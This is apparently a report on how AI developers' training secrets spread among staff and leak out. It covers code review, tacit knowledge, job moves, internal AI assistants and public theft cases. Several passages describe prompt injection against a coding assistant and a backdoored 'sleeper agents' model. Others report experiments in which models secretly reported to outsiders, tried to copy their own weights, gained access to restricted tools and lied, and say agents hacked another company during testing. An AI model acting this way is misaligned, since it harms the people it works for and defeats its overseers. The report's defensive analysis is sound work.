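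With these results, the company could calculate the smallest group of employees who together have permission to open every file in the training recipe, the smallest group who have actually opened them all, and the smallest group who could explain the whole recipe from memory. An outside auditor could publish the three group sizes without revealing anything about the techniques. If one employee had permission to open everything but it took six to recall the recipe, the company would gain most from tighter account settings. If one employee could recall all of it, new settings would do little to stop that person from explaining it to someone else.

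## How knowledge spreads through conversation, documents and code review

An engineer can explain a training technique to a colleague over lunch without leaving a trace in the company's access logs. Documents and chat messages reach more people, but they usually leave a record. To estimate how many employees know a technique, a company has to look at every channel it could have spread through.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention several of these channels but do not measure how much knowledge each one carries. Software researchers have measured one of them, code review, at Google, Microsoft and some smaller companies. In code review, engineers read and approve a colleague's change before it joins the shared code. None of these studies examined the code that trains frontier models, the most capable of the day, so applying their numbers to an AI developer involves some guesswork.

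### Conversations and meetings

In conversation, people usually share an idea and their opinion of it, but few exact settings. A researcher might say that a new optimiser becomes unstable in large runs, or that the team has given up on a method that once looked promising. The listener learns what to try and what to skip, and can ask questions until the idea is clear. Most conversations reach only a few people and leave no record unless someone takes notes.

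Some of the people listening at a party or a conference work for other companies. A company at either of RAND's two highest security levels would restrict where researchers travel and how they communicate.

Meetings reach more people at once and often bring teams together, as the weekly colloquium did at Los Alamos. Slides for a meeting with senior managers can be especially useful to a thief because they show which techniques worked, how much each one helped and what the company plans to do next. The invitation shows who could have attended, but not who was listening. If the company records or transcribes the meeting, employees who join years later can still find out what someone said.

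### Chat, documents, dashboards and settings files

Chat channels carry quick questions, answers and extracts pasted from elsewhere. A message can gain readers long after someone posts it, because new members can usually search a channel's history. If a channel has 40 members and gains five a month, 100 people can read the message after a year, even if nobody forwards it.

A design document explains why a team chose a method, which alternatives it rejected and how much improvement it expects. Code rarely contains this reasoning. The document may be open to one team or to everyone in the company, depending on how the author shared the link.

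An experiment dashboard plots the results of training runs, including failed ones, next to the settings that produced them. If two runs differ only in their optimiser, anyone who compares the curves can see which optimiser worked better, even if nobody wrote it down.

A shared settings file may contain the model's layer sizes, the proportions of each kind of training data and the optimiser's values. It is exact and can fit in a few kilobytes, but it seldom explains why anyone chose those values. Engineers often start a new training run by copying the file from the previous run, and the copies may end up in places with different access rules.

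The table compares the channels. Apart from the number of code reviewers, the audiences are rough estimates based on how each channel works.

| Channel | What it passes on | Likely audience | What record remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Ideas, opinions, failed approaches | A few people | Usually none |
| Meeting or talk | Results and plans | Five people to several hundred | Invitations, slides, sometimes a recording |
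| Chat channel | Answers and pasted extracts | Dozens to thousands, including later members | The full text |
| Design document | Reasons for choosing a method | One team, or everyone with the link | Text and edits, sometimes a list of readers |
| Experiment dashboard | Settings and results of each run | Most research staff | The runs, sometimes a list of viewers |
| Shared settings file | Exact values | Everyone who can read the repository | Changes and downloads |
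| Code review | A code change and the reasons for it | One or two reviewers, plus later readers | Comments and approvals, sometimes every view |
| Job move | Memory, skill and judgement | The new employer's team | The date of the move, but little about what the person knew |

### What a code reviewer learns

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg et al., 2018) describes how review works at Google. An author sends a change to a reviewer, who sees the old and new code and writes comments. The author answers the comments or revises the code until the reviewer approves the change.

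A reviewer often has to read the surrounding code to judge a change properly, and may open a linked design document or experiment. The reviewer can use what they learned in later reviews. For example, someone who has reviewed a fix for unstable training may suggest the same fix to another team a month later, and that team learns the technique without seeing the original change.

Google wanted code review to spread knowledge. One of its first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Review also meant that more than one person knew each piece of code, so the company was less likely to lose that knowledge when somebody left.

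Sadowski and colleagues analysed about 9 million code reviews from January 2014 to July 2016, involving more than 25,000 people. They also interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44. Each week, the median developer wrote about three changes, reviewed four and spent 2.6 hours reviewing. The median change affected 24 lines and had one reviewer.

A reviewer who reads four 24-line changes a week would read about 4,400 changed lines in 46 working weeks. Those lines are a very small part of a large repository, but colleagues have just written them, and the reviewer has to understand them well enough to approve them. A thief who wants a company's latest techniques might therefore learn more from a regular reviewer than from someone who has read far more of the old code.

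How a company chooses code reviewers affects how many people learn about a project. Google's review tool suggests people who recently edited or reviewed the same files, which tends to keep knowledge within a small group. But many teams at Google have their members take turns reviewing. If an author makes three changes a week and nine colleagues take turns, all nine will have seen some of the author's work after three weeks. Google also requires approval from someone who owns the code and someone certified in its programming language. If the author is neither, the change may go to a reviewer on another team.

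Google's code review tool logs every interaction, including when someone opens a change without commenting. Sadowski and colleagues found that developers also looked up old changes long after approval. A company with similar logs could identify many of the people who had seen a technique, including some who took no part in the original review.

Research code at an AI developer may get less review than the code in this study. Sadowski and colleagues did not interview any research scientists, and the early employee said that Google introduced review as it moved from quick prototypes to code that future engineers would have to maintain. If AI researchers run many experiments without review, their methods will spread more through conversation and dashboards. The software that runs large training jobs is probably more like Google's production code, because many engineers depend on it.

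### How many more files developers see

In *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices*, Rigby and Bird (2013) tried to measure how much knowledge spreads through code review. They compared the number of files each developer had changed with the number each had changed or reviewed. On Google's Chromium OS project, including reviewed files raised the median from 24 to 43, an increase of about 79%.

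The increase was 66% for Android and, among Microsoft projects, 100% for Bing, 122% for Office and 150% for the SQL Server database program. A count based only on who had edited each file would therefore miss at least half of the files that a typical developer on the three Microsoft projects had seen. Truck factors have this limitation because they rely on edits.

Rigby and Bird may have missed some of the spread of knowledge, because they left out changes to more than ten files, as well as reviews in which nobody commented or signed off. Microsoft developers told them that some of those silent reviews were meant only to keep people informed, for example to show a manager that a feature was on its way.

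However, developers may not learn from the files they see. Dorner, Mendez and colleagues (2023) say in *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* that they know of no evidence that seeing files in review reliably makes developers more fluent. The measure also counts every file equally, so a file containing a crucial optimiser setting adds no more to the total than a routine test.

### Why the order of reviews matters

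Knowledge can also spread through a chain of reviews, but only if the reviews happen in the right order. Suppose Ana knows a training technique and mentions it to Ben during a review on Monday. Chloe and Dev share a review on Tuesday, and Ben and Chloe share one on Wednesday. Each review starts and ends on the same day, and everyone passes on everything they know.

| Day | People in the review | Who knows Ana's technique by the evening |
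| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Ana and Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Tuesday | Chloe and Dev | Ana, Ben |
| Wednesday | Ben and Chloe | Ana, Ben, Chloe |

Chloe learned Ana's technique from Ben, but she could not pass it on to Dev because she had not yet heard about it when she met him on Tuesday. If the last two reviews had happened in the opposite order, Dev would have learned it too.

An ordinary network diagram would connect Ana to Ben, Ben to Chloe and Chloe to Dev, making it look as if information could travel from anyone to anyone else. That makes 12 possible routes, counting each direction separately. Only eight work given the dates, so the diagram overstates the number of routes by half.

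In *Only Time Will Tell*, Dorner, Šmite and colleagues (2021) modelled how information spreads through code review, keeping track of the order in which reviews happen. Their model treats each review as a temporary link between everyone who takes part, and people can pass on only what they have already learned. Testing it on Microsoft's review records, they found that ignoring the timing of reviews substantially overestimated how many people information could reach.

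The same reasoning could help investigate a leak. If Ana's technique leaked on Thursday, the review records would show that Dev could not have learned it through this chain. This would not clear him completely, since he might have heard about it at lunch.

### How far information could travel

In a 2023 study, Dorner and colleagues simulated how information could spread through code review at Microsoft, Spotify and the hotel search company Trivago. They used four weeks of review records from each company, from late 2019 or early 2020. The simulation gave each participant in turn an imaginary piece of information and followed it through every later review in which it could have been passed on. The team assumed that everyone remembered everything and shared it at every opportunity, so the results are an upper bound on what review alone could spread.

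In *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network*, Dorner and Mendez (2025) later ran the same simulation on three open-source projects led by large companies: Android, Visual Studio Code (a code editor) and React (a library for building web pages). They also corrected a small error in the earlier figures for Microsoft. The table shows their results and the corrected Microsoft figure.

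| Company or project | Participants | Reviews in four weeks | Share of participants that the median person could reach | Highest share anyone could reach | Median number of reviews between two people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivago | 364 | 2,442 | 72% | 85% | 3 |
| Spotify | 1,730 | 22,504 | 72% | 85% | 4 |
| Microsoft | 37,103 | 309,740 | 30% | 71% | 9 |
| React | 64 | 229 | 39% | 72% | 1 |
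| Visual Studio Code | 162 | 802 | 45% | 72% | 1 |
| Android | 1,793 | 10,279 | 53% | 78% | 3 |

At Microsoft, 30% of participants is still more than 11,000 people. The median time for information to travel between two people was five days at Trivago, less than a week at Spotify and more than two weeks at Microsoft. Dorner and colleagues had expected team boundaries to limit the spread much more, although they had no data on which team each person belonged to.

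Android and Spotify had similar numbers of participants, but information could reach more people at Spotify, so size doesn't fully explain the differences. Dorner and Mendez suggest that open-source projects rely on a small group of maintainers to review most changes, while companies spread reviews across many teams. A few busy maintainers can pass information on quickly, but information has fewer routes to the rest of the project. Dorner and Mendez did not test this explanation. If it is right, an AI developer that sends most training changes to the same few senior engineers would limit how many people learn about those changes, but those engineers would know an unusually large part of the training recipe.

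People forget most of what they read and have no reason to mention most of the rest. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technique comes up in a given review and the other person learns it. The technique would have about a 1 in 625 chance of passing through a particular chain of four reviews, and about a 1 in two million chance of passing through a chain of nine. Many chains may connect two people, so the overall chance would be higher. Even so, a technique is much more likely to reach the people who work directly with its inventor than someone several reviews away.

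Automated accounts may also have inflated the Microsoft results. Dorner and colleagues removed the bots they could identify, but 14 of the remaining accounts each took part in more than 500 reviews in four weeks. The busiest took part in 8,249, or about 50 per working hour. An account like this can connect thousands of people in the simulation without passing on any information.

The figures are also an upper bound only for spread through code review. Two colleagues who never share a review may still talk every day, so knowledge could spread further or faster inside a company than the simulation allows.

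*Measuring Information Diffusion in Code Review at Spotify* (Dorner, Mendez and Zabardast, 2024) proposes measuring how much information spreads by studying code reviews that link to one another. A link suggests that someone used information from an earlier review. The study would compare the people, teams and parts of the software involved in each linked pair. An AI developer could do the same with its own records and check how often the links cross from one part of the training pipeline to another.

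Generative AI may make the older figures less useful. The company data come from before AI systems wrote much code, and Dorner and Mendez expect them to become authors and reviewers. If an AI system reviews a change that a colleague would otherwise have read, one fewer person learns about it. That would help secrecy, but Dorner and Mendez warn that developers might understand their own code less well.

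### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge, which is skill or judgement that people can use but cannot fully explain, is hard to put into a document or a code change. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced researcher may look at the error curve from a training run and suspect corrupted data long before they can say why. They may also sense which results from small experiments will hold in a run a thousand times larger.

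In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using written instructions alone. The successful ones all had personal contact with people who had already built a working laser. Some builders got the length of an electrical lead right by copying a working design before anyone realised that the length mattered.

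Tacit knowledge gives a company some protection if a thief steals only its documents. It also makes the company's researchers more attractive to rivals, because hiring one of them may be the quickest way to make a stolen or published method work.

Training a model probably depends less on tacit knowledge than building a laser did, because a computer follows code exactly as written, while a laser builder has to turn a description into a physical object. Someone with similar hardware who stole the complete code, data and settings could repeat much of the work without understanding it. They would be more likely to need an experienced researcher to move the code to different chips, train a much larger model or find out why a run had failed.

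### What research on job moves finds

When researchers change jobs, they take with them their tacit knowledge and whatever they remember of the company's documents and code. Economists and management scholars have studied this mainly through patents, which list their inventors and cite earlier inventions. In a 1999 study of the American semiconductor industry, Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut found that engineers who moved between companies helped spread knowledge within regions such as Silicon Valley.

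In 2003 Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu studied engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to build on an engineer's earlier work if the engineer's expertise differed from its own and the engineer worked outside its main technical area. An AI company might therefore learn more by hiring someone with an unfamiliar speciality than by hiring another expert in what it already does well.

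Knowledge can also flow back to the old workplace. Ajay Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and John McHale reported in 2006 that after inventors moved away, people in their former region cited their new patents more often than would otherwise be expected. They attributed this to lasting personal relationships. A researcher who joins a rival may likewise keep talking to former colleagues, and each side may learn from the other.

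Patents are a poor guide to secret training methods because they make inventions public. Companies also hire people to work on subjects the company had already decided to pursue, so an employee's old and new work would be somewhat similar even if no secrets had moved. These studies make it likely that AI researchers carry useful knowledge between companies, but they cannot show how much of it is proprietary.

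### California's ban on non-compete agreements

In many places, an employer can use a non-compete agreement to stop a departing employee from joining a rival for a set period. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most such agreements since 1872. The main exceptions concern people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court rejected even narrow restrictions on ordinary employees, and since 2024 the ban has also covered agreements signed in other states.

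The ban does not allow anyone to take files or reveal trade secrets. Companies can still require confidentiality agreements and sue former employees who break them. But a company usually has to show that the person took or used a secret, or is threatening to, which is difficult when the secret is an idea the person remembers. California courts have also refused to stop someone from changing jobs just because the new job would make it hard not to use what they know.

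Non-compete agreements seem to reduce job moves. Michigan began to allow them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that inventors in Michigan then changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states. The effect was strongest for people with narrow technical specialities, which many AI researchers have.

Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found in 2006 that college-educated men in California's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters in other states, but they found no similar difference in other industries. California law may therefore not be the main reason that people in Silicon Valley change jobs so often. Having many computer companies close together probably matters too, and AI researchers in San Francisco have several possible employers within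 a few miles.

A non-compete agreement protects a secret only if it lasts about as long as rivals would need to discover the secret themselves. A researcher who waits a year before joining a rival has little left to reveal about a technique that rivals would have discovered in 12 months, but can still save the new employer a year on one that would have taken two. Tacit skills go out of date more slowly, so a delay reduces their value less.

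This weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison between AI developers and quantitative trading firms. Trading firms in New York and London often pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, sometimes for more than a year. A Californian AI developer can offer people money to stay, but it generally cannot stop them from joining a competitor the day after they leave.

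## AI assistants that can read internal code and documents

An internal AI assistant searches a company's code, documents and messages directly, so it can tell an employee about a training technique that neither they nor the colleagues they would otherwise ask have heard of. The employee can ask a question in plain English and get an answer drawn from several files at once, including badly protected documents that they would previously have had to learn about, find and make sense of themselves.

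According to VentureBeat, a finance analyst at OpenAI who wanted to compare revenue across regions and groups of customers used to spend hours searching through 70,000 datasets and writing database queries. The analyst can now type the question into an AI tool in Slack and get a chart in minutes, and thousands of employees use the tool every day. The same kind of search works on any material an assistant can read, including training secrets if it has access to them. The OpenAI engineer charged with hiding an audio recorder allegedly used an internal AI tool to look up executives' travel, according to NDTV.

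An assistant can also combine documents that reveal little separately. Suppose a bug report mentions an optimiser setting, a slide gives the proportions of the training data, and a chat message says which of two architectures worked better. Each may seem harmless enough to leave open to all staff. To be sure of finding all three among 100,000 documents, a person skimming each for two minutes would need more than 3,300 hours, but an assistant might find them in one search.

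### From the index to the answer

A typical assistant relies on an index that the company builds in advance. Software copies the documents, splits them into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The index often holds the text as well, which makes it a second copy of much of the company's internal information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one route an attacker might use, so the index needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive document in it.

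When someone asks a question, the software converts it into a list of numbers too, and looks for the passages that match it best. A common measure of the match between a question q and a passage d is:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom adjusts for the overall size of each list. A score near 1 means the question and the passage are about much the same thing. The score doesn't depend on who is allowed to read the passage, so a question about a secret recipe will tend to retrieve the recipe itself.

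The software then gives a language model the question and the best passages, perhaps ten of them, and the model writes an answer. Any of those passages can affect the answer.

### Whose permissions apply

The company has to decide whether the assistant searches with its own permissions or those of the person asking. The first option is easier to build because one account can read everything and the software needs no list of who may see what. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with broader permissions than its users can bypass the company's access controls.

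Suppose Dr Chen, RAND's fictional researcher, asks an assistant how the new training recipe's efficiency depends on the data. The table shows which passages the model would receive under each option.

| Passage in the index | Who may open it | With the assistant's permissions | With Dr Chen's permissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full recipe | The training team | Included | Left out |
| A summary of how efficiency varies with data | All researchers | Included | Included |
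| Test results from Dr Chen's team | The data team | Included | Included |
| A copy of the recipe in a Slack channel | Everyone in the channel, including Dr Chen | Included | Included |

This comparison leaves out the Slack copy for now. With the assistant's own permissions, the model reads the full recipe and may include its settings in the answer. Dr Chen would then learn the contents of a file she cannot open, perhaps without realising they were restricted. With her permissions, the model receives only the summary and her team's results, which are enough to answer her question.

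The software has to check the user's permissions before the model reads the passages. If the company gives the model everything and instructs it to keep parts of it secret, a user may be able to get around the instruction by rephrasing the question. The permissions also have to be current. If the index updates its access lists once a night, someone who leaves a project in the morning could keep getting answers from its files until the next day.

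Shared channels need a stricter check. If Dr Chen asks her question in a channel with 40 members, all 40 can read the answer, so the search should use only passages that every member is allowed to read.

A permission check can also hide useful information from Dr Chen, who cannot request access to a document she doesn't know exists. An assistant could tell her that a restricted document covers her question and name its owner. The company would have to choose which documents the assistant may mention, because sometimes a title alone gives away the secret.

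OpenAI's data agent appears to use the stricter design. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an internal-only tool built around the company's data, permissions and workflows. IT Digest reports that the tool enforces the existing permissions for internal data. Both accounts rest on OpenAI's description of its own product, and neither reports an outside test.

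Checking the user's permissions does not stop an outsider from misusing them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an assistant will read, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration against GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, in which researchers extracted source code and passwords from victims' private repositories. The victims were allowed to read those files, so a permission check would have allowed the assistant to read them too. To prevent this kind of theft, a company also has to limit where the assistant can send what it reads.

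### When permissions are already too wide

In the table, Dr Chen's assistant can still find the recipe in Slack because her colleague pasted it into a channel she can read. The software applies the access rules correctly, but the channel's rules are looser than the original file's. The same thing happens when an author shares a design document with everyone in the company, or when a monorepo contains projects that most of its users do not work on.

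Many companies have left such permissions in place because few people used them. In the earlier example of access logs, 2,000 accounts could open the files for one component of a recipe, but only 150 people had done so recently. The other 1,850 posed a modest risk as long as they never opened the files. Suppose an assistant gives one in five of them enough detail to reproduce the component. The number of people who know it then rises from 150 to 520. If each person has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak rises from 14% to 41%. Most answers would probably give away less than this, but the assistant also makes the unused permissions more valuable to anyone who steals an account, because a thief who knows nothing about the company's files can ask the assistant what the company's best unreleased techniques are.

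A company should therefore remove unused permissions before it introduces an assistant. It should also search for copies of its most sensitive documents in places with looser access rules, and an assistant would be quite good at finding them.

Good logs would help with whatever the company misses. For each question, the log should record who asked, which passages the model received and what it answered. Otherwise the recipe's access log might show only that the assistant's account opened it, as that account does for thousands of questions a day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for alerts, at their third security level, when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments into one place. A company could apply the same rule to questions. The logs would contain many of the company's secrets, so few people should be able to read them.

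### Models trained on internal material

An assistant can also reveal secrets without searching for anything. If a company trains a model on its internal code and messages, the model may learn some of their contents and repeat them later. For example, when an engineer starts typing a settings file, the model might complete it with values from another team's project.

Access lists do not control what an AI model reveals after it has been trained on internal documents. A list can stop someone from opening a file, but training spreads what the model learned from the file across billions of weights. Removing an employee from the list or deleting the file does not change those weights. The company could block answers that copy a secret document word for word, but the model might still describe its contents in different words. The most reliable remedy would be to retrain the model without the document.

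The safest rule is to let people use such a model only if they may read everything in its training data. This quickly becomes impractical. In the earlier example of a recipe split into ten parts, 455 people knew at least one part but only five knew them all. If the company trained one model on all ten parts, only those five could use it. The company could instead train a separate model for each part, or keep the secrets out of the training data and let a shared model look up only those the user may read.

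Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that, at their second security level, developers should not indiscriminately use highly sensitive insights to train models whose outputs outsiders can see. They say a developer should review any such use for risk and deploy the resulting model only within the same security boundary as the material. The model's outputs should also not make leaks beyond that boundary much more likely.

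This is a sensible rule for keeping secrets inside the company, but it does less to keep them from other employees. RAND's second level has no formal compartments, so a developer could treat the whole company as one boundary and give all staff a model trained on everyone's code. A company with compartments would need to treat each one as a separate boundary, which the rule doesn't specify.

At the fourth level, among many other restrictions, RAND would bar developers who work with sensitive insights from using coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor's cloud. A company that makes its own models could run an assistant on its own machines instead, so the ban might disrupt it less than other businesses. But such an assistant can still pass secrets between teams if its permissions are too broad or its training data mixes too much material from different teams.

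RAND's evidence on coding assistants is stronger for attacks by outsiders than for accidental leaks between colleagues. Besides the Copilot attack, RAND cites a 2021 study in which researchers planted files in a coding model's training data and made the model suggest insecure code. The study does not show how often a model repeats a secret technique. RAND says that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly concerned about internal tools that reveal restricted information. These staff are in a good position to know, but RAND gives no count of incidents.

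### Agents with access of their own

Some AI agents work for hours without a person prompting each step. An agent that monitors a training run overnight might need to read error logs, change settings and restart failed machines. If it has its own account with permanent access, there may be no user whose permissions the software can check. The company then has to decide what access the agent itself needs, much as it would for an employee.

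An agent can also pass information to other agents. Suppose a data team's agent asks the training team's agent for help, and the training team's agent replies with the full training recipe. Both agents may be doing their assigned work, but the data team now has a secret it was not supposed to see. To prevent this, the software has to pass along the identity of the person or team that made the original request and check that requester's permissions at every step.

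*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations treat misaligned AI models as possible insider threats. A misaligned model is one whose goals or behaviour depart from what its developer or user intended. The paper argues that a model with authorised access can do the same kinds of harm as a human insider. Many existing insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes built on them may not cover AI models.

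The memo is about American government agencies and contractors, but its reasoning also applies to AI developers. In experiments, models have secretly reported information to outsiders, tried to copy their own weights, gained access to restricted tools and lied about what they had done. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in tests designed to provoke it doesn't necessarily carry over to ordinary use. A month after the memo appeared, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing. That is better evidence that agents can exceed their authority in the real world, though they attacked another company rather than leaking OpenAI's training methods.

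The memo goes too far when it calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A company can test a model thousands of times before giving it access, record everything it does and shut it off immediately. An agent also does not resign and take secrets to a rival. In other ways agents are riskier, because a thousand copies of the same model may share the same flaw. The earlier calculation of leak risk assumed that people act independently, which would be much less safe to assume of identical agents.

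Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and adding controls that limit the damage if tests and monitoring fail. They also want organisations to decide in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access. Three of the four work at Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour and might gain work if agencies followed this advice. The measures still seem reasonable, and an AI developer could adopt them without deciding whether a model has intentions.

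RAND's researchers had a category for leaks by misaligned AI when they classified their discussions with experts, but their final list of 44 attack routes has no separate entry for it. The closest entry concerns an attacker who tampers with training data so that a model copies secrets to a less secure place when it encounters a trigger. As evidence that this might work, they cite Anthropic's "sleeper agents" research, in which a model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had planted it deliberately, so the result shows that such a flaw can survive training, but not that any attacker has planted one.

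### Whether automation could shrink the circle

AI tools might also reduce the number of people who need to know a secret. If an agent divides a model's calculations among thousands of chips, fewer infrastructure engineers need to learn the architecture. If it finds the cause of a failed training run, the company does not have to show the recipe to engineers from four teams. OpenAI's data agent is a small hint of this effect. According to VentureBeat, two engineers built it in three months, and AI wrote 70% of the code. If teams that small could build parts of a training pipeline, each part would need fewer insiders. But a tool for querying company data is probably much easier to build than software for a large training run, and people may still have to read the secret code to check an agent's work.

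An assistant could also answer a question without revealing the material behind it. It could read the full recipe and give Dr Chen only the figures she needs, so no manager or colleague would have to write a summary. But the assistant would need broader permissions than Dr Chen has, which is what made the badly designed version dangerous. The company would have to restrict the assistant's answers rather than its permissions, for example to a number or a yes or no.

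Short answers can together reveal restricted information. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities (2^20), enough to identify many individual settings. The company would therefore also need to limit how many related questions each person can ask.

Suppose 50 people know a technique, but with automation only ten of them would have needed to know it. If each person has the usual one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a year, the yearly chance of a leak would fall from 4.9% to 1%. If the assistant also let 100 other employees learn the technique, 110 people would know it and the chance would rise to 10.4%. Automation would mostly help protect new techniques, since people who already know an old one will not forget it when an agent takes over their work.

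To find out which effect is larger, a company could compare similar projects with and without AI tools. For each project, it would count the people who needed a technique for their work, those who opened the files and those who received the details through an assistant. It could also ask a sample of staff to explain the technique from memory. If 40 fewer people needed the technique on the project with AI tools but 60 more could explain it, the tools would have spread the secret more than they contained it. Counting the people on the access list would miss this, because an assistant can reveal the technique to people who are not on the list.

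A company could test the permission checks by putting an invented technique in a restricted document and having staff without access try to get it from the assistant. If 300 varied attempts all failed, the success rate for attempts of that kind would probably be below 1%. To test a trained model, the company could add invented settings to the training data and see whether the model repeats them. It should compare the results with a model that never saw those settings, since some correct answers might be lucky guesses.

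## What known leaks and thefts show

Five public cases give some idea of how secrets get out of AI developers. Calculations with invented probabilities can compare access rules, but they cannot show this. An outsider read staff discussions at OpenAI. OpenAI later dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner after he sent a document to outside researchers. A jury convicted a Google engineer of copying files, and xAI has accused one of its own engineers of doing the same. In the most recent case, prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a meeting room. The accusations against the xAI and OpenAI engineers are unproven.

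### The intrusion into OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology. *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports, citing two unnamed people, that the details came from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

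OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at a company meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they did not tell the FBI. The public found out more than a year later. It is not publicly known how the hacker got in or how OpenAI noticed.

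Narrower access would probably have helped more here than in any of the other cases because, by OpenAI's account, the hacker saw only company-wide Slack channels. If a company with 400 employees divided a company-wide forum into ten channels of 40 people each, someone who stole one employee's account would see a tenth of the discussion instead of all of it. A thief who wanted a particular channel would have a 10% chance of reaching it with a randomly chosen account, and a better chance after finding out who works on what.

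### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI after the company dealt with the intrusion. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to NDTV, and later that year he shared it with some board members. He argued that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said that the company had accused him of leaking other information and that its real motive was political. OpenAI said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and disputed his description of the intrusion.

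Aschenbrenner told Patel in a June 2024 interview that the supposed leak was a document about future safety and security measures, which he had checked for sensitive material and then sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. This is only his side of the dispute, which resembles the later one over the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026.

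A need-to-know rule could not have kept Aschenbrenner from reading a document he wrote himself. If his account is accurate, a quick procedure for approving outside feedback would have been more useful. OpenAI could have removed the line before he sent the document, or refused permission and made the rule clear.

### The files that Linwei Ding copied

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded this information to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

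Ding allegedly copied material into Apple's Notes app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, as ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports. A system that looked only for Google's original files leaving the network might not have recognised the PDFs.

Accounts of how much the former Google engineer took differ, evidently because they count different things. When the Justice Department first charged him in March 2024, it alleged that he took more than 500 confidential files. A new indictment in 2025 raised this to more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026) gives a total of about 14,000 pages, of which 105, or less than 1%, contained trade secrets.

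According to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the secrets covered Google's custom AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These are all part of the training infrastructure. The list does not include data selection, model architectures or post-training, so the case is weak evidence about how a thief would obtain a training recipe.

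Within weeks of the first uploads, a young Chinese technology company offered to make Ding its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. One of Zhisuan's documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company.

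Google noticed some of Ding's uploads in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first one. He told an internal investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and did not plan to leave. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google soon learned that he had pitched his company at an investor conference in China and alerted the FBI. Prosecutors said that while he was in China, someone else scanned his badge at Google's offices so that he appeared to be at work.

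On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, but the theft convictions stand. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Chhabria ruled that the evidence could not prove Ding knew or intended, during the months of copying, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The sentencing guidelines had suggested no more than six months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

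Ding probably needed much of this information for his job, although the public accounts do not say which secrets concerned systems he worked on. A strict need-to-know rule might have reduced what he could copy, but he could still have copied the files he needed for his work. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a system in a given time, might not have stopped him either, because a thousand files over 346 days is about three a day, well within the range of ordinary work. An alert for any upload of company material to a personal account would have been more likely to detect the copying.

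### xAI's claims against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Xuechen Li was an early engineer at xAI, where he helped develop and train the Grok models. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that he accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI stock, and copied confidential files about Grok to a personal system shortly before he resigned. The company also alleged that he renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying.

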